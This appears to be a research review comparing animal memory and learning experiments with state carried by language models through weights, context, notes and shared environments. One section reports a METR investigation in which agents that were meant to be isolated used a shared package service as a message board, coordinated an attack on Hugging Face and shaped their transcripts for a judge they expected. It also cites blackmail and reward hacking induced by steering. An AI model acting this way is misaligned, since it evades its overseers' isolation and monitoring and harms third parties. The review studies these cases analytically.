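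Reid and colleagues ran 24 moulds on clean agar and 24 on agar that another mould had already covered with slime. On the covered agar, a mould still left a trail but could not tell it from the slime already there. Within 120 hours, 96% of the moulds on clean agar reached the glucose, compared with 33% on the covered agar. The moulds on covered agar spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already explored.

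The moulds' average speed was about the same on both surfaces, so the slime coating did not slow them down. Without the barrier, moulds on the two surfaces also took similar times to reach the food, and only one in each group failed, which suggests that the coating did not mask the smell of glucose. The coating hindered the moulds only when they needed to detect where they had been.

This experiment is a good example of how to test for external memory because it makes the record uninformative without changing the organism, its abilities or its goal. The control without a barrier shows whether losing the record matters when the task doesn't require information about the past. Many memory experiments with agents lack either this kind of intervention or the control. If a researcher deletes an agent's notes file, for example, the agent may fail because it wastes time looking for the file rather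 than because it needed the contents.

A closer equivalent would replace the notes with useless ones of the same length and style. The researcher would run the agent on tasks where earlier attempts matter and on tasks where they don't. If the agent did worse on both, the replacement notes would be distracting it. StateLM's sentence-finding test partly follows this design, since notes gave the 14-billion-parameter model no advantage when the whole text fitted into the context. But the other condition was a plain model that received only part of the text, not StateLM with useless notes.

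The slime experiment doesn't rule out that the mould also keeps records inside its body. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, describes how tubes near a food source grow thicker, which can store the food's location in the shape of the cell. A third of the moulds on covered agar also escaped the trap, perhaps by chance. Reid and colleagues argue that external traces were the first step in the evolution of memory. Their results are consistent with that idea but don't establish it, because experiments on a living slime mould can't show whether external or internal memory came first.

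### Messages that later agents found

A new session of a coding agent can resume from the working files an earlier session left, and can learn what that session tried from the history of changes to the program. Developers rely on this history, but measuring how much it alters the agent's behaviour would require comparing runs with and without it. More generally, *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows that a model's outputs can carry information that the model recovers when it later receives them as input.

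The largest documented case of agents using such traces occurred by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the computer-security skills of many agents at once. OpenAI had set the agents up to be isolated from one another, but they shared a service that OpenAI provided for installing software packages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board and left more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

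Some of the traces that persisted were by-products of ordinary work. Before any agent wrote to the others, some had noticed records of packages that other agents had installed. The agents then left deliberate messages, including questions, research results, assignments and conventions for coordinating the work, such as marking who owned a task or telling others to stop.

About ten hours after one agent had started the board, a new agent with the same task found it. The newcomer did not share the first agent's context, but the first agent gave it a written dossier on the unfinished research, and the newcomer took over the work. It began assigning tasks to other agents, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents.

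The text also preserved mistakes. Many agents assumed that an automated judge would read their transcripts, and the first agent passed this assumption on to the newcomer. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. Someone who saw only an agent's task would have struggled to explain why the agent was so concerned about its transcript.

Agents also treated reading as irreversible. Some warned newcomers away from certain information on the board because they expected to lose credit if it appeared in their transcripts. Once an agent had read a message, its context held a copy that would remain even if the original were deleted.

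METR's evidence is observational. In the more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts it had, agents often responded explicitly to earlier messages, so there is little doubt that the board affected them. METR also concludes that the agents reached some milestones they could not have reached alone. But nobody ran the same agents with the board emptied or filled with irrelevant text, so the size of the effect is unknown. METR also relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable to read the transcripts. A small part of the communication was missing from its data.

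Stored text has no effect until something reads it. Activity on the board fell sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

### State or merely input

People can agree about what slime trails and notes do but disagree about whether to call them memory. Reid and colleagues define memory as the storage and retrieval of information about past events, which includes the slime trail. *Thoughts from the forest floor* adopts a similar definition and explicitly includes computers. A saved note or a message board would also qualify.

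Other biologists describe the same slime more cautiously. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* calls it a "self-produced cue", which suggests something the mould senses rather than remembers. Even Reid, Beekman and colleagues, in *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions*, list memorising visited places and marking them with a cue as separate ways to avoid going back.

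This is part of a philosophical dispute about the extended mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the mind of a forgetful person who relies on it. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that such accounts need to specify what makes a process cognitive, and that being connected to a mind isn't enough. *Slime Mould, Extended Mind and Stigmergy* (2012), a Man Without Qualities blog post about the slime-mould study, accepts their objection but holds that the mind is extended in another sense, through stigmergy. In stigmergy, marks that organisms leave in the environment guide later behaviour, as ants' scent trails do.

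The same division appears in work on language models. Liu and colleagues regard StateLM as a model that manages its own state, and Anthropic describes memory as changing Claude from a "stateless chat interface" into a collaborator. Lin places logs, profiles and document stores outside the model, and argues that current models lack the stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. Yet he also argues that evaluators of an assistant should examine the whole deployed system, including its memory, so on his account a system can have a memory that its model lacks.

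The best argument for treating a note as input is that its origin doesn't affect how the model processes it. If a user typed the same words at the same place in the prompt, an ordinary transformer would compute the same probabilities. A different company's model could also read the note, so nothing in it is specific to the model that wrote it.

But if this argument showed that the system has no state, it would also show that a rat's memories are not part of the rat's state. The rest of the rat's brain has to respond to a memory trace before the trace can affect behaviour, and one could draw a boundary around the rest of the brain and call the trace its input. Whether the system has a state depends on where one draws the boundary, as with Ashby's magnetised tape.

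A note is input if the system is defined as the model alone, but it may be state if the system also includes the model's software and store. Two experiments can establish whether it is. The first changes the earlier events and checks whether the note changes. The second changes the note, keeps the present request the same, and checks whether behaviour changes. The slime mould's trail passes both tests, because the mould's route determines where the slime lies and masking the slime changes the route.

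A company's style guide affects an assistant's replies, but if no earlier session can alter the guide, it is a fixed input and not part of the assistant's state. An error log that no session ever opens changes with events but doesn't affect the assistant's behaviour, so it isn't part of the state either. If an employee rewrites the style guide after the assistant makes mistakes, the assistant's past does affect its future, but only through the employee. The guide is then part of the state only of a system that includes the employee.

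Even when both conditions hold, it can remain unclear whose state it is. In the Y-shaped maze, the moulds avoided the slime even though it came from another culture of the same laboratory stock. On the message board, what one agent wrote changed what hundreds of others did. Reid and colleagues describe an ant colony's network of scent trails as the colony's collective memory. The board's contents were similarly a state of the group of agents and the service they shared, and no single agent's history would explain them.

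To test what the note contributes, a researcher could move Monday's note from the database assistant to a second model that has never worked on the database. If the second model then asks for confirmation more often than it does without the note, and the original assistant asks less often than before, the record of the failures was in the note. The two models might still respond to the note differently, because each has its own disposition to act on what it reads.

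## Which animal-learning inferences hold for language models

Psychologists can infer from a rat's behaviour that it has retained something from an earlier event, because its body is always there to carry it. The same inference holds for a language model only if some carrier, such as a saved note, could have changed after the earlier event and then affected the later behaviour. Unlike a rat's memory of a maze, a saved note can be moved from one assistant to another.

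### Latent learning in the weights

Rats that had explored a maze without food improved sharply once food appeared. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, looked for the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The weights held the hidden state, because training continued during the stage without reward.

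In their reward training, a model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the answer's reward. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In the unrewarded stage, the researchers set A to 1 for every answer, right or wrong, so the model trained on its own ungraded work. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

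| Model | Before training | After the unrewarded stage | Reward throughout | Unrewarded, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Models trained first without reward and then with it scored only 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models rewarded throughout. Most of the largest gain comes from two tests with 30 and 40 problems, on which the two-stage Qwen 1.5B model solved five more problems. The figures are also each model's best average, which favours lucky results. The settings list 500 steps for each kind of training, so the two-stage models may have had twice as many updates.

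It isn't obvious what improved the models before any reward. One candidate is in the formula, which divides each answer's contribution by its length. Let π(o) be the probability that the model writes answer o, and |o| its length in tokens. If E is the average over the model's answers and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase in the weights, the expected first training step is

E[∇ log π(o) / |o|] = ∇ E[1/|o|]

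This step makes short answers more likely. Without the division by length, the step would be zero on average, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Setting A to 1 therefore slightly rewards short answers, which would raise scores if long answers had been hitting the 3,072-token limit before reaching a result. This calculation is original analysis, and comparing answer lengths before and after the unrewarded stage would help test it.

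Xiong and colleagues give a proof that performance can't fall during this stage, assuming that the tokens whose probability has risen since the start tend to be the better ones. At the first step no probability has risen yet, and their formula leaves the model unchanged, so the proof doesn't explain how the improvement begins.

Llama 8B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 23.0% to 64.4% after training without reward. Nothing in the training indicated which answers were correct, so the model probably already had most of the necessary ability and began to use it more reliably. The maze, by contrast, gave the rats new information. The rats' errors also barely fell until food appeared, whereas the models improved visibly before any reward. The experiment shows that training without reward can change behaviour, but it is a poor match for latent learning.

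### Latent learning from past episodes

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) came closer to the maze experiments by training small transformers to find objects in simulated mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects. The model practised finding 15 of them and passed the other five many times on the way. The researchers later told it to go to one of those five.

Another experiment used codebooks that matched 40 input symbols with output symbols. The model read each complete codebook during training, but some entries never came up when it practised encoding messages. Afterwards it could recite the codebook, and it could encode with those entries if the codebook was in its context, but otherwise it scored close to zero on them. It failed in the same way on reversed facts. For example, a model might learn that Plato taught Aristotle but be unable to say who taught Aristotle.

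The weights therefore contained the information in a form the model could use for the practised task but not for a new one. When software put a relevant past episode back into the context, the model did very well on codebooks and reversals. It also improved in the mazes, but still did far worse there than with practised objects. Irrelevant episodes helped little. The software always supplied at least one relevant episode, so a real memory store that has to search for relevant episodes would probably help less.

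Having the episode in the context was not enough. When the training material contained no examples that rewarded using earlier text in the same document, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks.

Latent learning thus holds within a session, and across sessions if something returns the episode to the context. It holds less well for information stored only in the weights. Lampinen and colleagues found better results when ordinary associations suggested the answer, as when a model that has read about many winged birds infers that eagles have wings. They also cite work in which language models combined facts from separate training documents, though usually with low accuracy. A model's failure to answer a question in an empty session therefore doesn't show that its weights lack the information.

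### Conditioning and priming

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an experience changes what a model does when nobody reminds it of that experience. Each of the 300 items has a learning stage, then distracting conversation, then a test in which only the first response counts. All three parts, about 500 tokens in total, are in the context, so the context carries the state throughout.

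A hundred items teach an unfamiliar rule, such as a tool that takes its arguments in reverse order. Another hundred pair a signal, such as a keyword or file type, with a bad result four times, as in classical conditioning. After two unrelated turns the signal returns, and the model should avoid the action that failed. The rest test priming by giving the model an evocative or a dry technical passage and later asking it to invent something, such as a name or slogan.

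None of the 17 models scored above 66% overall. DeepSeek-R1 came first, with 76.3% for rules, 69.7% for conditioning and 49.9 for priming. The priming score is another model's rating of how strongly the passage's theme shows in the reply, not a percentage of correct answers, and the top band of its scale ends at 95. The five doctoral students who took the test supposedly scored 100% on all three parts, so their priming results must use a different measure. DeepSeek-R1 averages 73.0% without priming, and the top overall score is low partly because it combines the priming rating with two accuracy scores.

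Models did much worse at suppressing a response (17.6%) than at adopting a preference (75.0%). For instance, they learned which directory to use 72% of the time, but learned from a user's confusion to avoid jargon only 4% of the time. The evidence was still in the context, but the models did not use it. A strong habit from training, such as explaining things in technical terms, may outweigh a few bad outcomes. But the tasks also differ in difficulty, so a fairer comparison would use the same two tools throughout, and teach some models to avoid one and others to prefer the other.

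The priming design closely fits the definition of a state because the distracting text and the final request are identical and only the earlier passage differs. Rating pairs of replies that both followed dry passages would show how much of a theme the judge finds by chance. For conditioning, psychologists would also want a control in which the signal and the failures both occur but not together. Without it, a model that becomes careful after any failure could pass the test.

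Qin and colleagues describe the ability they test as unconscious. Their scores can't establish this, because a model would also pass if it privately reasoned about the earlier failures and then avoided the tool. Adding a memory store had mixed effects. MemAgent raised its base model's overall score by 3.9 points, while MEM1 lowered its base model's overall score by 2.1 points and cut its accuracy on rules from 50.7% to 27.0%.

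In some recurrent designs, the link with conditioning is exact. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, shows that DeltaNet updates its memory matrix S by a classic rule of animal learning:

S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS)

The key k corresponds to the signal, the value v is the outcome, and β is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, as in the rule that Song and colleagues used for fear. If a tone already predicts a shock, a light that later accompanies the tone should gain little strength, because almost no error remains. Psychologists call this blocking. For cues that don't overlap, the proportion blocked after p pairings of the tone is 1 − (1 − α)^p, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.3 and eight pairings, the proportion is 94%.

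Blocking was much weaker in trained networks. Qiao measured 8.4% blocking in one-layer models with DeltaNet's rule, compared with 0.2% for plain linear attention, whose updates contain no error term. The standard attention in most current models doesn't correspond to any of these learning rules, so the prediction doesn't apply to them.

### Suppressed behaviour in a new context

Rats' extinguished fear came back when they returned to the box where they had learned it, so extinction had not erased the fear. The same inference holds for a model's weights, since code-like prompts brought out misaligned answers that Dubiński and colleagues' models rarely gave to standard questions. The procedures differed, however, because those models were trained on the good and bad examples together, whereas a rat learns the fear before extinction starts.

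Within a session, an ordinary transformer can still attend to text that later messages have contradicted. An assistant that stopped using a nickname can start again because the nickname is still in the transcript. A recurrent model may no longer hold the contradicted information. In Qiao's calculations, showing the signal without the outcome removed 97% of the response under DeltaNet's rule and none under plain linear attention.

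### Relearning after unlearning

Developers sometimes train a model further to remove dangerous or private knowledge, a process called unlearning. If the model later relearns the material unusually fast, its weights may have kept a trace of it, as in Ebbinghaus's savings when relearning nonsense syllables. The model's relearning speed has to be compared with the learning speed of a model that never learned the material, because the material may just be easy to learn.

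*BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that left almost no detectable knowledge in one test. One pass of training on the forgotten material then weakened the unlearning, as it also did for a rival method, PDU. But the retraining data contained the material itself, so a model that had never seen it would have learned some of it too.

Retraining a model on data that lacks the forgotten content avoids teaching it that content again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recover forgotten content after training on harmless data of this kind. The natural control is a model trained from scratch without the forgotten content, which should not produce it after the same retraining. If only the unlearned model produces the content, its weights must have kept something. *BLUR* (2025) reports similar recovery of biosecurity knowledge after training on general-purpose data.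 Recovery was stronger when that data overlapped more with the data used for unlearning.

The models being compared should also start at the same level of performance, as Wagner and Thomas's rats did. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares unlearning methods at checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material, then measures how much each model recovers on questions held out from the retraining. In these comparisons, adding the paper's own method reduced the recovery.

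Retraining doesn't always recover what a model was made to forget. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested a model that also processes images. Retraining on 20% of the forgotten images raised its accuracy on questions about them only from 29.3% to 30.6%. A different retraining method might have recovered more, so this result is weaker evidence that the knowledge was erased than recovery would be that a trace remained.

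Savings, the faster relearning of something extinguished, holds for the weights, but researchers can detect it only by training the model further. It makes less sense for a transcript, because restoring the deleted text restores everything at once. In recurrent memory, savings depends on the update rule. Qiao found that DeltaNet's rule shows none because extinction erases the trace.

### A month in storage

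Time alone can also bring extinguished fear back. In Song and colleagues' model, the rat's expectation that an old cause is active again is proportional to

Σ e^(−k·Δt) + b

The sum runs over the occasions when that cause was active, Δt is the time since each one, and k sets how fast each occasion's contribution fades. Just after extinction, the recent safe trials dominate. After a month, all the exponential terms are close to zero and the safe and dangerous causes have the same small baseline b, so fear returns.

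Spontaneous recovery is the clearest case of an animal inference that fails for a language model, because an idle model computes nothing. Its stored weights and saved transcripts don't change just because time passes. If every carrier of state is unchanged, the same request gives the same distribution of answers a month later.

A suppressed behaviour may still come back later, when the date in the system prompt, the memory summary, the files or the model itself may have changed. To separate the effect of the date from the effect of other changes, a researcher could rerun a saved session today with next month's date in the prompt, then rerun it next month with today's date. Any difference from the original in today's run comes from the date, while a difference in next month's run means something else in the system has changed.

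Within a session, later tokens could stand in for the passage of time. Qiao proves that an extinguished response can't recover in the simplest recurrent memories as long as later keys don't overlap with the extinguished key. He also trained 60 small models and found no recovery. An apparent rise of 8.1% in a two-layer model shrank to 0.3% after he compared it with a signal the model had never seen and kept the test within familiar text positions. None of these models had more than two layers, so the experiments are weak evidence about large models.

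Forgotten material can also return while a model trains on other things. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) describes language models trained repeatedly on the same documents in a fixed order. They forgot each document while training on the others, then became better at predicting it shortly before they trained on it again. This resembles spontaneous recovery in behavior, but training on the other documents was changing the weights throughout.

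### Working for an outcome that has lost its value

To pass an outcome devaluation test, a model would need to combine two separately stored facts, that an action produces a certain result and that the result is no longer worth having. If both facts are in the context, it only has to combine two pieces of text. If it learned them from separate training documents, the failures that Lampinen and colleagues found suggest that it would often struggle to combine them in a session where neither is in the context.

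The closest experiment uses the prompt to vary the value of a result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models on essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each model did the same task twice, with prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded. In three of the four sets of outcomes, success would save the lives of members of a particular religion, country or animal species. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome then compared the two pieces of work.

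The paper reports that models didn't reliably do better work when offered an outcome they preferred. This isn't evidence of habit, because the models may already have been doing their best in both conditions. A choice between two tools would be a better measure, because the model can't choose both. A researcher could establish in the context which tool produces which result, make one result worthless, and record the model's next choice before it gets any feedback.

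Even a clear success wouldn't reveal how the system had reached its choice. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that early revaluation studies changed only rewards, so two explanations fit them. An animal might plan through the steps, or it might store how often each result follows each action and compute

value of action a = Σ M(a, s) · R(s)

where M(a, s) is the stored frequency of result s after action a, and R(s) is its present reward. Lowering R changes the choice under both explanations. Changing which results follow which intermediate steps can separate them, because the planner adjusts at once while the stored M is out of date.

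An agent could also fail because it lacks skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore gives an agent ordinary capability tests before changing the grid it has to cross. Some changes keep the difficulty the same, so lack of skill is a less likely explanation if the agent then does worse. The paper also uses probes to test whether the activations contain information about the goal.

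### One variable behind several behaviours

Neal Miller argued that thirst is a single variable if different causes of thirst have matching effects on several measures. In an ordinary transformer, any such variable u follows from the text and the weights, so it can't predict behaviour better than the complete text does. It can still be a much simpler description. For every behaviour i, the claim would be

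P(behaviour i | text) = fᵢ(u(text))

If frustration is the only variable involved, two very different conversations that produce the same amount of frustrated language should also produce the same amount of cheating. If they don't, the inference to a single variable fails. Jhaveri and colleagues' tests already gave evidence against a single variable, because Gemma's expressed frustration diverged from its self-reported feelings.

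*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews the case for states resembling pleasure and pain in language models. In one study, strengthening a "desperate" direction in the activations increased both blackmail and reward hacking, so one internal change can affect two behaviours. Miller's argument would require that different ordinary causes of such behaviour act through this direction, which the study doesn't show.

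In another study, Ren and colleagues gave each model pairs of transcripts, labelled as though the model had been the assistant, and asked which experience had made it happier. They also asked for happiness ratings from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47, which corresponds to about 22% shared variation. The measures agreed more closely in more capable models.

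The transcripts were in the context, so the models could have answered by judging the text. Williams argues that experiments of this kind don't distinguish a pleasant or unpleasant state from a preference, a value judgement or role-play. To test this, a researcher could present the same transcripts as another assistant's. If the ratings didn't change, they would be judgements about conversations and wouldn't require a state that belongs to the model. The evidence for a single drive is therefore weak at present, although steering shows that some internal variables affect more than one behaviour.

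### Copies and independent subjects

A researcher with a model's weights and a saved session can test the same subject with and without one event, using a fresh copy for each test, which a psychologist cannot do with a rat. The researcher can also give the same history to several different models.

These copies create a different problem. A thousand sessions with one model give a precise estimate for that model, but they aren't a thousand subjects. For an experiment with m models and n sessions per model, the uncertainty in the average is

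variance = B/m + W/(m·n)

where B is the variance between models and W is the variance between sessions of one model. More sessions reduce only the second term. Suppose models differ with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the behaviour occurs in 40% of sessions. A thousand sessions with one model leave a standard error of about 10 points for models in general. A hundred sessions with each of ten models reduce it to about 3.5.

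Even different models may not be independent. The 17 models in Qin and colleagues' benchmark come from seven developers, with five models from OpenAI and four from Alibaba, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. Forks of a conversation share everything up to the fork, so even a hundred forks provide evidence about what follows from one history and little evidence about others. Sessions that can write to the same memory store or folder may also influence one another. In an extreme case, hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were acting on the same messages.

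### Resetting and transplanting caution

A researcher can use saved copies to locate a state. In this example, which uses invented numbers, on Monday the database assistant refuses 10% of a fixed set of requests to change the database, and by Thursday it refuses 40% of the same set. The researcher has saved the transcript, notes, files and model version from both days, and keeps the system prompt and date constant.

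The researcher starts from Thursday's system and replaces one carrier at a time with Monday's version, recomputing the cache whenever the transcript changes. The researcher then does the reverse, inserting one of Thursday's carriers at a time into Monday's system. Each condition has 1,000 runs, each on a fresh copy.

| Carrier changed | Refusals after resetting it in Thursday's system | Refusals after transplanting it into Monday's system |
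|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| Transcript | 36% | 14% |
| Notes | 17% | 25% |
| Environment | 29% | 13% |
| Weights | 40% | 10% |

The weights made no difference, so the provider had not made the model more cautious. The notes mattered most. Resetting them lowered refusals by 23 points, but transplanting them raised refusals by only 15. Resetting the environment lowered refusals by 11 points, and transplanting it raised them by 3. The transplants probably had smaller effects because the note is an instruction to check the error log before each change, and Monday's log contains no errors. Transplanting the notes and the files together would test this. If that raised refusals to about 36%, the two would account for nearly all of the increase.

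The result for the transcript is less certain. With 1,000 runs per condition, two rates near 40% can differ by about 4 points by chance, and two rates near 10% by about 3. The transplant gives some evidence of a small effect, while the difference in the reset is at the limit of what the experiment can detect.

Resetting the note and the log one at a time can hide their effects. Suppose each contained a full warning, and either was enough to produce 40% refusals. Resetting one would change nothing because the other would still be there, so a researcher who ran only these resets would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Transplanting either one into Monday's system would show its effect by raising refusals from 10% to 40%.

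The transplanted note also needs a control, such as a similar note that reports successful changes, because any added text about databases might cause some refusals.

### Verdicts by carrier

| Inference | Weights | Context and cache | Notes and environment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent learning | Keep the information, often in a form the model can't use for a new task | Works if the episode is in the text | Work if software retrieves the episode | Holds within a session, and across sessions with retrieval |
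| Conditioning | Further training can create lasting associations | Works in part, but models are poor at suppressing a response | Need to return to the context, with mixed results so far | Holds within a session, unevenly |
| Priming | Supply fixed associations but no record of the passage | Works while the passage is in the text | Could work if a note repeats the theme | Holds within a session |
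| Return of suppressed behaviour in another context | Fine-tuned models show it | Earlier text can bring the behaviour back | An old note or file can do the same | Holds |
| Savings | Need a control model that never learned the material | Restoring the text leaves nothing to relearn | Restoring the file leaves nothing to relearn | Holds during training |
| Recovery through time alone | Don't change in storage | Doesn't change in storage | Change only if software or people alter them | Fails for an idle model |
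| Outcome devaluation | Models may not combine facts from separate training | Both facts can be in the text | Could supply either fact | Open |
| One drive behind several behaviours | Set how strongly the model reacts to events | Would carry the current level | Could restore the level in a new session | Not established |
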